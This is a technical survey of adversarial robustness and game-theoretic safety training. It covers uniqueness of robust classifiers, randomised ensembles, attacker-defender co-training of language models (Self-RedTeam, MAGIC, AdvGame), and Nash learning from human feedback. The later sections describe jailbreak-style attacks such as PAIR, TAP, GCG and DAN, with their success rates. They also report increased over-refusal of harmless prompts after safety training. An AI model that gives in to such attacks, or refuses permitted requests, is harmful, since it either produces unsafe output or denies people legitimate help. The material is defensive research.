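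Two regions that differ only where no data lie can still have different errors under attack, so uniqueness needs a new definition. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) calls the minimiser unique up to degeneracy if, for any two minimisers A₁ and A₂, every region that contains their overlap and lies within their union is also a minimiser. When the data have a density, this holds if and only if some optimal attack leaves no probability where the two labels are equally likely.

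Two of Frank's examples show how much depends on the data and the budget:

- **Two equally common bell curves of equal width, with means −1 and 1.** For ε < 1, the only solution is to split the line at 0. For larger ε, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, so uniqueness fails.
- **Inputs spread evenly over [−1, 1], with label +1 having probability 1/4 to the left of 0 and 3/4 to the right.** Without an attacker, the best boundary is 0. For any ε up to 1/3, every boundary between −ε and ε is optimal under attack, so uniqueness fails for arbitrarily small budgets.

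In the second example with ε = 0.2, every boundary from −0.2 to 0.2 has a worst-case error of 0.40, but the error without an attack ranges from 0.25 at the centre to 0.30 at the ends. Two developers could therefore both solve the robust problem exactly and ship classifiers with different accuracy when there is no attack.

Non-uniqueness also affects training with a substitute loss. A substitute is consistent if driving it to its minimum always drives the 0–1 error under attack to its minimum. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that, for data with a density, adversarial training with a convex loss is consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. It is still an open problem, in general, when well-behaved data give uniqueness.

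### A strictly convex cost makes the attack unique

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, obtain a stronger kind of uniqueness by changing the attacker's penalty for moving inputs. Their classifier may give each input any probabilities over K labels, and the loss is the probability of a wrong label. The attacker may move inputs any distance but incurs a penalty, for example (distance/ε)ᵖ with p > 1. The penalty must be strictly convex, grow faster than distance, and satisfy a technical condition on its shape. As p grows, the example penalty approaches the hard budget, but the result does not cover the hard budget itself.

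If the inputs of each class also have a density, the optimal attack is unique for any number of classes. The attacker wants to minimise the sum of two terms:

(best accuracy any classifier can reach on the attacked data) + (cost of the attack).

The first term is the maximum of functions that are linear in the attacked distribution, so it is convex. The second is strictly convex, by the following argument:

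1. Take two different attacked distributions, ν₀ and ν₁. The cheapest way to reach each one is a map that sends every input to a single destination.
2. To reach an even mixture of ν₀ and ν₁, the attacker can follow each map half of the time. This costs the average of the two original costs.
3. That plan sends some inputs to two destinations. With a density and a strictly convex cost, the cheapest plan is unique and never splits an input, so a cheaper plan must exist.

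The cost of the mixture is therefore strictly below the average. A strictly convex function has at most one minimiser, so there cannot be two optimal attacks. The strict convexity comes entirely from the attacker's cost. The classifier's side of the game is still linear, so the classifier's uniqueness needs a separate proof. For two classes whose inputs each occupy a connected region, Kim and Kwon prove that the robust classifier is unique where there is data, unless the attack pairs off both classes completely.

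The optimal partition divides each class into the part left distinguishable and the parts merged with each combination of other classes. With two classes, the attack determines this division, but with three, even a unique attack may not. Suppose that at some point the attacked densities of classes 1, 2 and 3 are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1. The attacker might be merging half of class 1's density with class 2 and the other half with class 3, or merging half with both classes and leaving the other half alone. Both give the same densities. Kim and Kwon leave open whether the optimal partition is nevertheless unique for three or more classes.

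An equilibrium exists under far weaker assumptions. The supporting theorem allows hard budgets and also covers both penalties used by Pinot and colleagues. Their game therefore has an equilibrium if the classifier may assign any probabilities to the labels, although it has none in deterministic strategies.

The hard budget causes instability, as Kim and Kwon show with three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Distance is the sum of the horizontal and vertical moves, and the budget is 1. The attacker can move all three classes to the origin, which forces an error of 2/3. If the third class starts even slightly further left, the attacker can no longer make it overlap with either of the others, and the error drops to 1/3. Under the strictly convex cost, equilibria computed from growing samples have subsequences that converge to an equilibrium for the true distribution.

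That convergence can be slow. The bound on the excess risk of a classifier fitted to n samples falls like n^(−1/d) for inputs of dimension d ≥ 3, so with d = 10, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data. The central limit theorems describe how the minimum risk computed from a sample varies between samples. When the dual problem has a unique solution, this variation is approximately normal and shrinks like 1/√n. The first theorem describes variation around the average of the computed minimum over samples, which may differ from the true minimum risk. The second removes this bias by adding noise to the data.

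### Training a mixture

To compute an equilibrium, Meunier and colleagues fix a list of L classifiers and learn only their probabilities. The worst-case risk is convex in these probabilities. At each step, their first algorithm finds a strong attack on the current mixture, measures each classifier's loss under it, and shifts probability away from classifiers with high loss. If the attack search misjudges each loss by at most δ, the best mixture found in T steps has a risk within

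2δ + 2M√L/√T

of the optimum for that list. With L = 10, M = 1 and a perfect attack search, a guarantee of 0.01 takes 400,000 steps, and finding the best attack is usually NP-hard.

A second algorithm replaces the worst attack with a soft maximum over m randomly sampled perturbations. The soft maximum comes from a KL penalty of strength α on the attacker. It makes the objective smooth, so accelerated gradient descent has an error of order 1/T² after T steps. A small α keeps the bias low, but the bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/α)/√m. With M = 1, reducing α from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the number of samples needed for the same bound by about 22,000.

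On synthetic data in two dimensions with ten random linear classifiers, the best mixture beat the best single classifier once the attack budget exceeded 2. On CIFAR10, attacks on one network often work on others, so a fixed list of networks was not enough. Meunier and colleagues therefore also trained the networks, alternating between updating one network's weights and updating the probabilities. Mixtures of two to four networks were more than 1 percentage point more robust than one adversarially trained network, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Training took about 4, 8 and 12 times as long for two, three and four networks. The results are from the better of two runs for each setting, and the researchers say the computation required makes it hard to draw precise conclusions.

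Pinot and colleagues reported a much larger gain from a simpler method. They adversarially trained one network, trained a second on attacks against the first, and used the second 20% of the time. On CIFAR10, accuracy under a PGD attack rose from 0.42 to 0.55, while accuracy without an attack fell from 0.83 to 0.80. But an attacker who targeted only the first network would reduce its accuracy to 0.42, assuming it is as robust as the baseline. Even if the second network were always right, the mixture's accuracy would then be at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.54. The attack in the test was therefore weaker than this alternative, and the measured gain is too high.

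*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a mixture is at least as robust as its least robust member, but this guarantees nothing if that member has no robustness. The same paper shows that a deterministic classifier that averages the members' outputs can be less robust than every member. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a safer way to make a randomised classifier deterministic, by taking a majority vote over enough sampled copies of it. The resulting classifier's loss under attack stays close to the original's.

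The conversion matters because the equilibrium value applies to an attacker who knows the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn. An attacker who can resubmit an input faces a newly drawn classifier each time. If an attack works half the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 99.9%.

Training the members also makes the problem non-convex again, because the expected loss is linear in the probabilities of a finite mixture but still non-convex in each network's weights. The zero duality gap applies to the game over all distributions on Θ, and the error bound applies to a fixed list, so neither guarantees that alternating updates will reach an equilibrium.

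## Does red-team co-training have a unique equilibrium?

A language model already plays a mixed strategy, because it samples its answers from a probability distribution. Red-team co-training is therefore already the kind of game that classifier developers get only by randomising. Here ρ(x) is the probability that the attacker sends prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the defender responds with answer y, and r(x, y) is the score from a judge, usually another language model. Most published experiments use small open models, though *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a much larger version that OpenAI used to harden GPT-5.6.

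In the zero-sum form, the defender tries to raise the expected score and the attacker tries to lower it:

V(ρ, π) = Σₓ Σᵧ ρ(x) π(y|x) r(x, y).

Red-team co-training always has an equilibrium if prompts and answers have a maximum length, but it often has many. A KL penalty can make the equilibrium unique, but the defender at that equilibrium may then give some unsafe answers.

### Monotone, but with many equilibria

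As in the mixed classifier game, V is linear in each player's policy, so the game is monotone however erratic the judge's scores are, but its equilibrium need not be unique. A game with two prompts shows why:

| | Unsafe answer | Refusal | Safe and helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −1 | 0 | none exists |
| Prompt 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In equilibrium the attacker sends prompt 1, where the defender can do no better than refuse and score 0. On prompt 2 the defender only needs an expected score of at least 0, since otherwise the attacker would switch to prompt 2. Always refusing and always helping both meet this condition. So does giving an unsafe answer one third of the time and a helpful one otherwise, because −1/3 + (2/3)(0.5) = 0. All these defenders are in equilibrium and have the same value, but their rates of unsafe answers on prompt 2 range from 0 to 1/3.

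### The safety theorem behind Self-RedTeam

To prove that an equilibrium defender answers every prompt safely, Liu and colleagues assume that an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a plain refusal scores 0. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt x₀ unsafely.
2. An attacker that always sends x₀ would bring the expected score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium score is also −1.
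3. A defender that refuses every prompt would score at least 0 against that attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching, which is a contradiction.

The argument depends on refusals scoring zero. If the judge also gave them −1, the defender in step 3 would gain nothing by switching. Liu and colleagues consider a score of zero realistic because reward models usually rate helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so a refusal counts as safe but unhelpful. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge's ratings.

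Liu and colleagues write that the theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence". The training objective also differs from V because it rewards using the required output format and rewards the attacker for preserving the intent of the original request. They treat these terms as soft constraints on the policies and argue that the theorem applies unchanged to the constrained game.

However, the proof needs some repair for that game. The example constraints forbid the defender to refuse harmless prompts and require the attacker to remain able to write them. This excludes the defender that always refuses and the attacker that always sends x₀. The proof can instead use a defender that refuses only harmful prompts and an attacker that moves only part of its probability to x₀. The guarantee then covers only prompts that a permitted attacker can send.

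### Safe on average or safe every time?

*MAGIC* raises a different objection, which is that the proof assumes the defender has a single answer to each prompt, with a single score. If the defender samples its answers, the same argument shows only that the expected score on each prompt is at least 0, so good answers can offset unsafe ones. On prompt 2 above, for example, an equilibrium defender can be unsafe a third of the time.

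*MAGIC* replaces the Nash equilibrium with a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. An optimal defender gives only answers with the highest available score. If every prompt has a safe fallback that scores at least 0, the highest score is at least 0, so every answer the defender might give is safe. On prompt 2, the only optimal defender always gives the helpful answer.

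This removes the unsafe equilibria but may still leave more than one equilibrium, because several answers may tie for the highest score and several prompts may suit the attacker equally well. *MAGIC* assumes a unique equilibrium "for simplicity" and otherwise allows any rule for breaking ties. The safety theorem holds without this assumption because it covers every subgame perfect equilibrium.

The objection is also weaker for the scores used in training. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both sum two rewards, one for a harmless answer and one for refusing harmful prompts and helping with harmless ones. A safe refusal of a harmful prompt and a safe, helpful answer to a harmless one both earn the maximum. If every prompt allows an answer with this maximum score, the equilibrium value is also the maximum. The expected score on each prompt must then equal the maximum, so the defender never gives a lower-scoring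 answer, and an ordinary Nash equilibrium already ensures that every sample is safe. The attacker's policy is completely undetermined, however, because every prompt gives it the same result against this defender.

Subgame perfection is also hard to train for. The defender learns only from prompts the attacker writes, so training does not directly shape its answers to prompts that never appear. *MAGIC* calls an exact equilibrium generally intractable for language models and approximates it with alternating updates, freezing one player while the other takes several gradient steps. Alternating updates can cycle even when a saddle point exists, as in the linear classifier example.

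### One network in two roles

Both theorems assume that each player can choose its policy freely. Self-RedTeam instead uses one network for both roles, with different instructions for each. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) does the same and credits the zero-sum coupling with stabilising training. But zero-sum rewards alone cannot ensure stability, as the spiral on xy showed, and sharing weights creates another problem.

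Suppose both players in the game xy must use the same number θ. The minimiser's gradient step moves θ by −θ and the maximiser's moves it by +θ. The two cancel, so training can stop at any θ, although the only equilibrium is θ = 0. A language model has more freedom because it can learn to behave differently under each role's instructions. Liu and colleagues normalised the learning signal separately for each role and found this important for performance. *MAGIC* uses separate networks to avoid conflicting gradients.

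### Dropping the zero-sum assumption

AdvGame also trains separate models, but its rewards are not zero-sum. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum attacker's task is too easy. The attacker can win without exposing a safety failure by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good safe reply.

They change the attacker's objective. In each round, the attacker must rephrase a harmful or harmless request without changing its intent. The defender earns its reward by complying with harmless requests and deflecting harmful ones, which means offering safe, related information. The attacker's goal is to make the defender do the reverse, complying with harmful requests and deflecting harmless ones. Gibberish helps neither player, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake a harmful request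 for a harmless one, or a harmless request for a harmful one.

Each player's objective also includes a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from its reference model. One purpose is to keep the attacker's prompts close to readable text. The penalty also makes each player's best policy unique.

### Why the regularised equilibrium is unique

Take one prompt, and let R(y) be the defender's reward for answer y and π₀ its reference policy. The defender maximises

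Σᵧ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖π₀).

Now define π*(y) = π₀(y)exp(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser. The attacker does not appear in the formula. It affects how often the defender sees a prompt, but not the best way to answer it.

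Once the defender's answers are fixed, each prompt x has a fixed expected reward u(x) for the attacker. The attacker then faces the same kind of problem, and its only solution is

ρ*(x) = ρ₀(x)exp(u(x)/β)/Z′,

where ρ₀ is its reference policy and Z′ again normalises. The pair (ρ*, π*) is therefore the unique Nash equilibrium. Since ρ* gives positive probability to every prompt that the reference attacker could write, none of those prompts drops out of the defender's objective. The attacker's penalty thus closes the gap that *MAGIC* closes with subgame perfection.

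The equilibrium is unique because the defender's optimum doesn't depend on the attacker, so one can solve for the defender first and the attacker second. This works even though the game is not monotone. Suppose there are two prompts, β is 0.1, the attacker earns 1 for an unsafe answer, and both players start at even odds. Call this point z. At a second point z′, the attacker has moved a small probability t to prompt 1, and the defender's unsafe rate is t higher on prompt 1 and t lower on prompt 2. With the defender's objective taken prompt by prompt, the product (F(z) − F(z′))·(z − z′) is about −0.8t², whereas monotonicity requires it to be nonnegative. The coupling between the players would cancel in a zero-sum game, but it doesn't here because only the attacker reacts to the other player.

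### How safe is the unique defender?

Suppose an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns 0, and β = 0.1. On some prompt, the reference model gives an unsafe answer with probability 0.999. The equilibrium probability is then

0.999e⁻¹⁰ / (0.999e⁻¹⁰ + 0.001) ≈ 0.043.

The penalty lets training divide the odds of an unsafe answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Starting from odds of 999 to 1, that still leaves an unsafe answer about 4.3% of the time. The result is very sensitive to β and to the reference model:

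| Reference model's unsafe rate | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.01% | 0.04% | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | below 0.01% | 0.4% | 40% |
| 0.999 | below 0.01% | 4.3% | 87% |
| 0.9999 | below 0.01% | 31% | 99% |

Without regularisation, the equilibrium defender would never give the unsafe answer. Regularisation therefore gives the developer a unique solution but removes the guarantee of safety on every prompt. The attacker also favours prompts on which the defender is more often unsafe. Suppose the reference attacker is equally likely to send this prompt or a second one, on which the reference defender is unsafe half the time. If the attacker scores 1 for each unsafe answer, it sends the first prompt 61% of the time in equilibrium.

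The unsafe rate in the example depends on the reward gap divided by β. AdvGame's main version, DPO-MD, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without an explicit reward model. It assumes that the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds that the judge prefers one answer to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a judge that prefers the safe answer only 73% of the time. If the judge prefers it 99% of the time, the gap is 4.6 and the unsafe rate becomes negligible. The rate would also be negligible with a gap of 1 and β = 0.01, the coefficient in Self-RedTeam's training.

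An alternative version, IPO-MD, maximises the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer to that of a rival policy. Paulus and colleagues show that each player's problem then becomes its own small min-max game, which is strongly convex-concave and so has one solution. But because preference probabilities are bounded, the effective gap is only 1/2 even if the judge always prefers the safe answer, and the unsafe rate in the example is 87% at β = 0.1. Both versions have a unique solution, but we can infer little about its safety from its uniqueness.

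### From a table to a trained defender

The proof treats a policy as a table with a separate, freely adjustable probability for every prompt and answer. Such a table is infeasible because 100,000 possible tokens (words or word fragments) give 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. A network computes its probabilities from shared weights, so a change that improves one answer can make others worse. The objective is concave in the table's probabilities but generally not in the weights, so the uniqueness proof does not apply to networks.

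A second gap would remain even with a table, because the optimal defender π* knows the original request and whether it was harmful, while the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the trained defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker uses that prompt for each. The defender's problem then depends on the attacker, so the two-step argument fails. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that the trained defender must infer the missing information from the prompt. AdvGame uses a judge to reject rewrites that change the intent of the request, which should make ambiguous prompts rarer but cannot rule them out.

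### AdvGame's results

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on harmful and harmless requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each one twice. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, then compares the two prompts using those answers, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. Both the models that generate the training data and the final models use moving averages of the weights. All versions used β = 0.1, and each run had up to 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 GPUs.

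The table shows attack success rates as percentages. HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN are fixed sets of adversarial prompts. PAIR, TAP and GCG are automated attacks that adapt to the model under test.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
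| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama, original | 25.0 | 58.6 | 49.3 | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 11.5 | 32.3 | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4 | 6.4 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |

AdvGame is far more robust than Self-RedTeam against PAIR and TAP, which produce prompts that a person can read. Against GCG, which produces unreadable text and needs access to the model's weights, AdvGame does no better than Self-RedTeam on Qwen and about equally well on Llama. This fits the design, since the KL penalty keeps the attacker near readable text and the defender rarely sees anything else in training. In the tabular game, π* would be equally well defined on readable and unreadable prompts. Paulus and colleagues say they focus on natural-language attacks and suggest filtering out unreadable text by other means.

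The gains came with some increase in over-refusal. On harmless WildJailbreak prompts that resemble attacks, Qwen's compliance fell from 100% to 94.4%, and Llama's from 98.8% to 69.9%. General abilities mostly did not decline, and Qwen's score on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 55.5 to 61.3.

The trained attacker's success rate is a rough check on whether the pair is near equilibrium. With ten attempts per request, the attacker succeeded on 55.6% of requests against the original Qwen model and on 11.3% against its own defender. GCG, which produces unreadable prompts, reached 25.3% against that defender, so the trained attacker is far from a best response if such prompts are allowed.

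### Which parts of the method matter?

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaged models | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Removing the averaged models did the most damage, leaving AdvGame worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests. Paulus and colleagues suggest that a model generating its own training data may overfit to its latest changes, and that averaging smooths these out. But averaging made results worse with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers for scoring above their group's average. With averaged models, GRPO's HarmBench rate rose from 14.9% to 33.6%.

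They found GRPO unstable in this game. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, made GRPO co-training work by training the attacker first and normalising several reward signals separately, although the attacks became less varied. The instability therefore depends on the training method as well as the game.

Keeping the attacker fixed made almost no difference on HarmBench but doubled the success rate on WildJailbreak. The tabular theory predicts no difference as long as the fixed attacker sends every prompt with nonzero probability. In practice, the attacker determines which prompts the defender trains on, and therefore how well the defender's weights generalise.

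The three projects' results differ on how much a learning attacker adds. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak. The projects used different judges, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| System and model | Before training | Fixed attacks or fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
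| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |

In MAGIC, training against a fixed attacker led to a lower attack success rate than full co-training, but the defender complied with only 81.2% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 94.5% after co-training. A learning attacker may therefore improve the balance between safety and helpfulness even when it does not improve safety alone.

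### Signs of equilibrium during training

In Self-RedTeam's training runs, the share of the defender's answers to its own attacker that were harmless rose to almost 100%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that training reached the safe region their theorem describes. Other attackers still succeeded, including PAIR, which broke the trained Qwen2.5-7B 18.5% of the time, down from 30.5%. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 80% of the tested behaviours, down from 88%. The theorem covers only a single exchange, which excludes the X-Teaming result but not the PAIR result, since PAIR attacks with a single prompt.

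*MAGIC* paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 320 HarmBench requests. The attacker improved early, the defender caught up, and the results then levelled off, which *MAGIC* describes as reaching an equilibrium. Results would also have levelled off if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks. Five automated attacks still succeeded against the trained Qwen2.5-7B 11% to 55% of the time. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game and warns that such training can settle into a "shallow equilibrium" that hides the remaining weaknesses.

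### Is the non-zero-sum game better?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, separate models, use of preferences and averaging, so comparing the two overall cannot isolate the effect of dropping the zero-sum assumption. The GRPO version of AdvGame is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, with separate models and swapped rewards as the main changes. On Qwen, it lowered the attack success rate from 16.8% to 14.9% on HarmBench and from 41.1% to 22.3% on WildJailbreak. Switching to preferences and averaged models lowered the rates further, to 4.7% and 8.5%.

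MAGIC keeps the safety rewards zero-sum but uses separate models for the attacker and defender. In its own tests on Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% for Self-RedTeam, and GCG attacks succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 22.5%. A zero-sum game can therefore produce gains as large as AdvGame's. Gibberish may still be a problem for some zero-sum attackers, but these results do not show that swapping the rewards made AdvGame's defender robust.

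## Which robust RLHF formulations are well-posed?

In AdvGame, the KL penalty made the solution unique. Ordinary RLHF has the same penalty and no opponent, so by the same argument its only solution for each prompt x is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x),

where r is the learned reward, π_ref is the reference policy and Z(x) is the normalising constant. The solution is also stable. If the learned reward is wrong by at most δ on every answer, the log-odds between any two answers are wrong by at most 2δ/β. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the odds could be off by a factor of up to 2.7.

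Ordinary RLHF is therefore well-posed over policies, though not over network weights. But it treats the learned reward and the training data as fixed. Robust versions let an opponent choose a rival policy, the reward or the data, and some drop the KL penalty.

### Preference games

Most reward models assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). These scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, but a group can have such preferences even if each member is consistent. If three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

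Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore drop the score and learn the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a person prefers y to y′. Two policies then compete to give the preferred answer:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(π′‖π_ref).

P(π ≻ π′) is the average preference when each policy samples an answer. It is linear in each policy, so the penalties make the objective strictly concave in π and strictly convex in π′. An equilibrium exists by the minimax theorem.

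Uniqueness follows from the monotonicity product. Take two pairs of policies, (π₁, π₁′) and (π₂, π₂′), and let d = π₁ − π₂ and d′ = π₁′ − π₂′. With P as a matrix, the preferences contribute

−d·Pd′ − d′·Pd = −d·(P + Pᵀ)d′.

Because P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1, every entry of P + Pᵀ is 1. The expression is therefore minus the sum of the entries of d times the sum of the entries of d′. Both sums are zero because each policy's probabilities add up to 1. The preferences thus contribute nothing to the product, however cyclic they are. What remains comes from the penalties:

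β[KL(π₁‖π₂) + KL(π₂‖π₁) + KL(π₁′‖π₂′) + KL(π₂′‖π₁′)].

This is positive unless the two pairs are identical, so the equilibrium is unique. Since the two players could swap roles, both must play the same policy at that equilibrium. The two KL terms for each player add up to at least the squared distance between its policies, which makes the game strongly monotone with μ = β.

Strong monotonicity again limits the effect of errors. If every preference probability is wrong by at most δ, the probabilities in the equilibrium policy change by at most δ/β in total, however many answers are possible. Ma and colleagues' game for choosing among agents has the same structure, and its equilibrium remains unique when the penalty also includes a cost for deploying each agent.

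### Three answers in a cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.9. Without a penalty, the only equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Now let the reference policy give A with probability 0.8 and B and C with probability 0.1 each. The regularised equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)exp(P(y ≻ π)/β),

which has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the win rate against the policy itself as the reward. Solving it numerically gives:

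| β | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.334 | 0.316 | 0.350 | 50.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.416 | 0.158 | 0.426 | 60.3% |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.078 | 0.134 | 78.4% |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.097 | 0.103 | 78.1% |
| reference policy | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 78.0% |

As β grows, the solution moves from uniform to the reference policy, but not in a straight line. At β = 0.1 the most likely answer is C, because C beats the reference policy's most likely answer. At β = 1 the solution is slightly easier to beat than the reference policy itself, because it less often gives B, the only answer that beats C. In every row with a penalty, the solution is unique, but an opponent that always answers C wins more than half the time.

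In this example, the rewards that a Bradley–Terry model learns depend on how the compared answers are sampled. If they are sampled from the reference policy, C wins 78% of the time on average, A 50% and B 22%. The fitted reward therefore ranks C first, and RLHF without a penalty would always answer C, which loses to B 90% of the time. If the three answers are sampled equally, they all get the same reward, and RLHF with a penalty returns the reference policy unchanged. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence on sampling arises whenever the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the preferences. A flexible enough preference model, trained on enough data, avoids it.

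They also give an example in which the preference game is stable without a penalty. Three groups of people each have one firm preference (B over A, A over C, and C over B) and are otherwise indifferent. If the first group is one percentage point below a third of the population and the other two are equal in size, the equilibrium probabilities of answering A, B and C are 33.8%, 33.8% and 32.3%. If the first group is one point above a third, they are 32.8%, 32.8% and 34.3%. The same change would make the policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward switch from always answering A to always answering B.

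### Nash-MD, EGPO and the proximal point method

Three methods aim for the regularised equilibrium and have guarantees for the last iterate. Their theorems cover different kinds of policies.

**Nash-MD**, from Munos and colleagues, adapts mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to probabilities. At each step, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy, formed by averaging their log-probabilities with weight ηβ on the reference, where η is the step size. The next policy multiplies the blend's probability for each answer by exp(ηP(y ≻ blend)) and renormalises. With a suitably shrinking step size, the policy after T steps satisfies

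KL(π*‖π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) applies extragradient to the logits θ, the unnormalised log-probabilities. Its updates use the equilibrium condition θ = θ_ref + Pπ/β. The trial step and the real step each move θ a fraction ηβ of the way towards the right-hand side. The bound on KL(π*‖π_T) is then multiplied by 1 − ηβ at each step. Noise in the estimated preferences adds an error floor but doesn't change this factor.

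The theorem requires a step size η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible answers. In the cyclic example with β = 0.1 and a start at the reference policy, EGPO is guaranteed to bring the KL divergence below 0.01 in about 260 steps, while Nash-MD's bound requires about 80,000. But there can be 10⁵⁰ possible texts of just ten tokens, which makes the permitted step so small that EGPO's guarantee has no practical value. Nash-MD's bound does not depend on |Y|.

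EGPO can also reach a duality gap of ε in the unregularised game in roughly 1/ε steps if the developer sets β in proportion to ε. Cai and colleagues describe this general approach.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) applies the **proximal point method** to policies with shared parameters, which the other two papers do not analyse. Plain self-play, in which a policy takes gradient steps against a copy of itself, is guaranteed to converge in the last iterate only if β is above a threshold that depends on the parameterisation. The proximal point method removes this threshold by solving a sequence of games, each with an extra KL penalty of strength β/s that keeps the new policy close to the previous one. With s = 0.1, the total penalty in each game is 11 times as strong as the original. Because the extra penalty is measured from the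 previous policy, which changes with each game, it does not bias the final solution. A smaller s makes each game easier to solve but requires more games.

This guarantee holds if, up to an approximation error, the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from optimal (a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). Tiapkin and colleagues verify this condition for tables of probabilities and for a class of well-behaved parameterisations, but not for deep networks in general. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of the network's weights as the second anchor.

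| Method | Policies covered | Last-iterate guarantee | Win rates with language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | tabular | KL of order 1/T | 59.8% against RLHF |
| EGPO | tabular | KL bound shrinks by 1 − ηβ per step | 77.4% against the reference policy; 53–56% against Nash-MD |
| Proximal point (Nash Prox) | some parameterised policies | suboptimality ε after about 1/ε² steps | 53.4% against online DPO; 56.3% against online IPO |

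The win rates come from different models, tasks and judges, so they are not comparable across rows. Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on text summarisation. The best version put a weight of 0.125 on the reference policy when forming the opponent. It beat pure self-play 59.2% of the time and a policy trained only against the reference policy 83.7% of the time. They caution that the comparison with RLHF is not a fair test, because Nash-MD uses a preference model and RLHF uses a reward model.

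Zhou and colleagues used a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters as the true preference. Their theory assumes answers are sampled uniformly from all possible answers, but most of those would be gibberish, so they sampled from the current policy at a high temperature instead. All the pairwise results fit a single ranking, with EGPO first and the reference policy last, so they contain no cycle and the experiment does not show how the methods perform under cyclic preferences. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as non-transitive because Magnetic Preference Optimization, the method of Wang and colleagues, beat Nash-MD head to head but had a slightly lower win rate against the reference policy.

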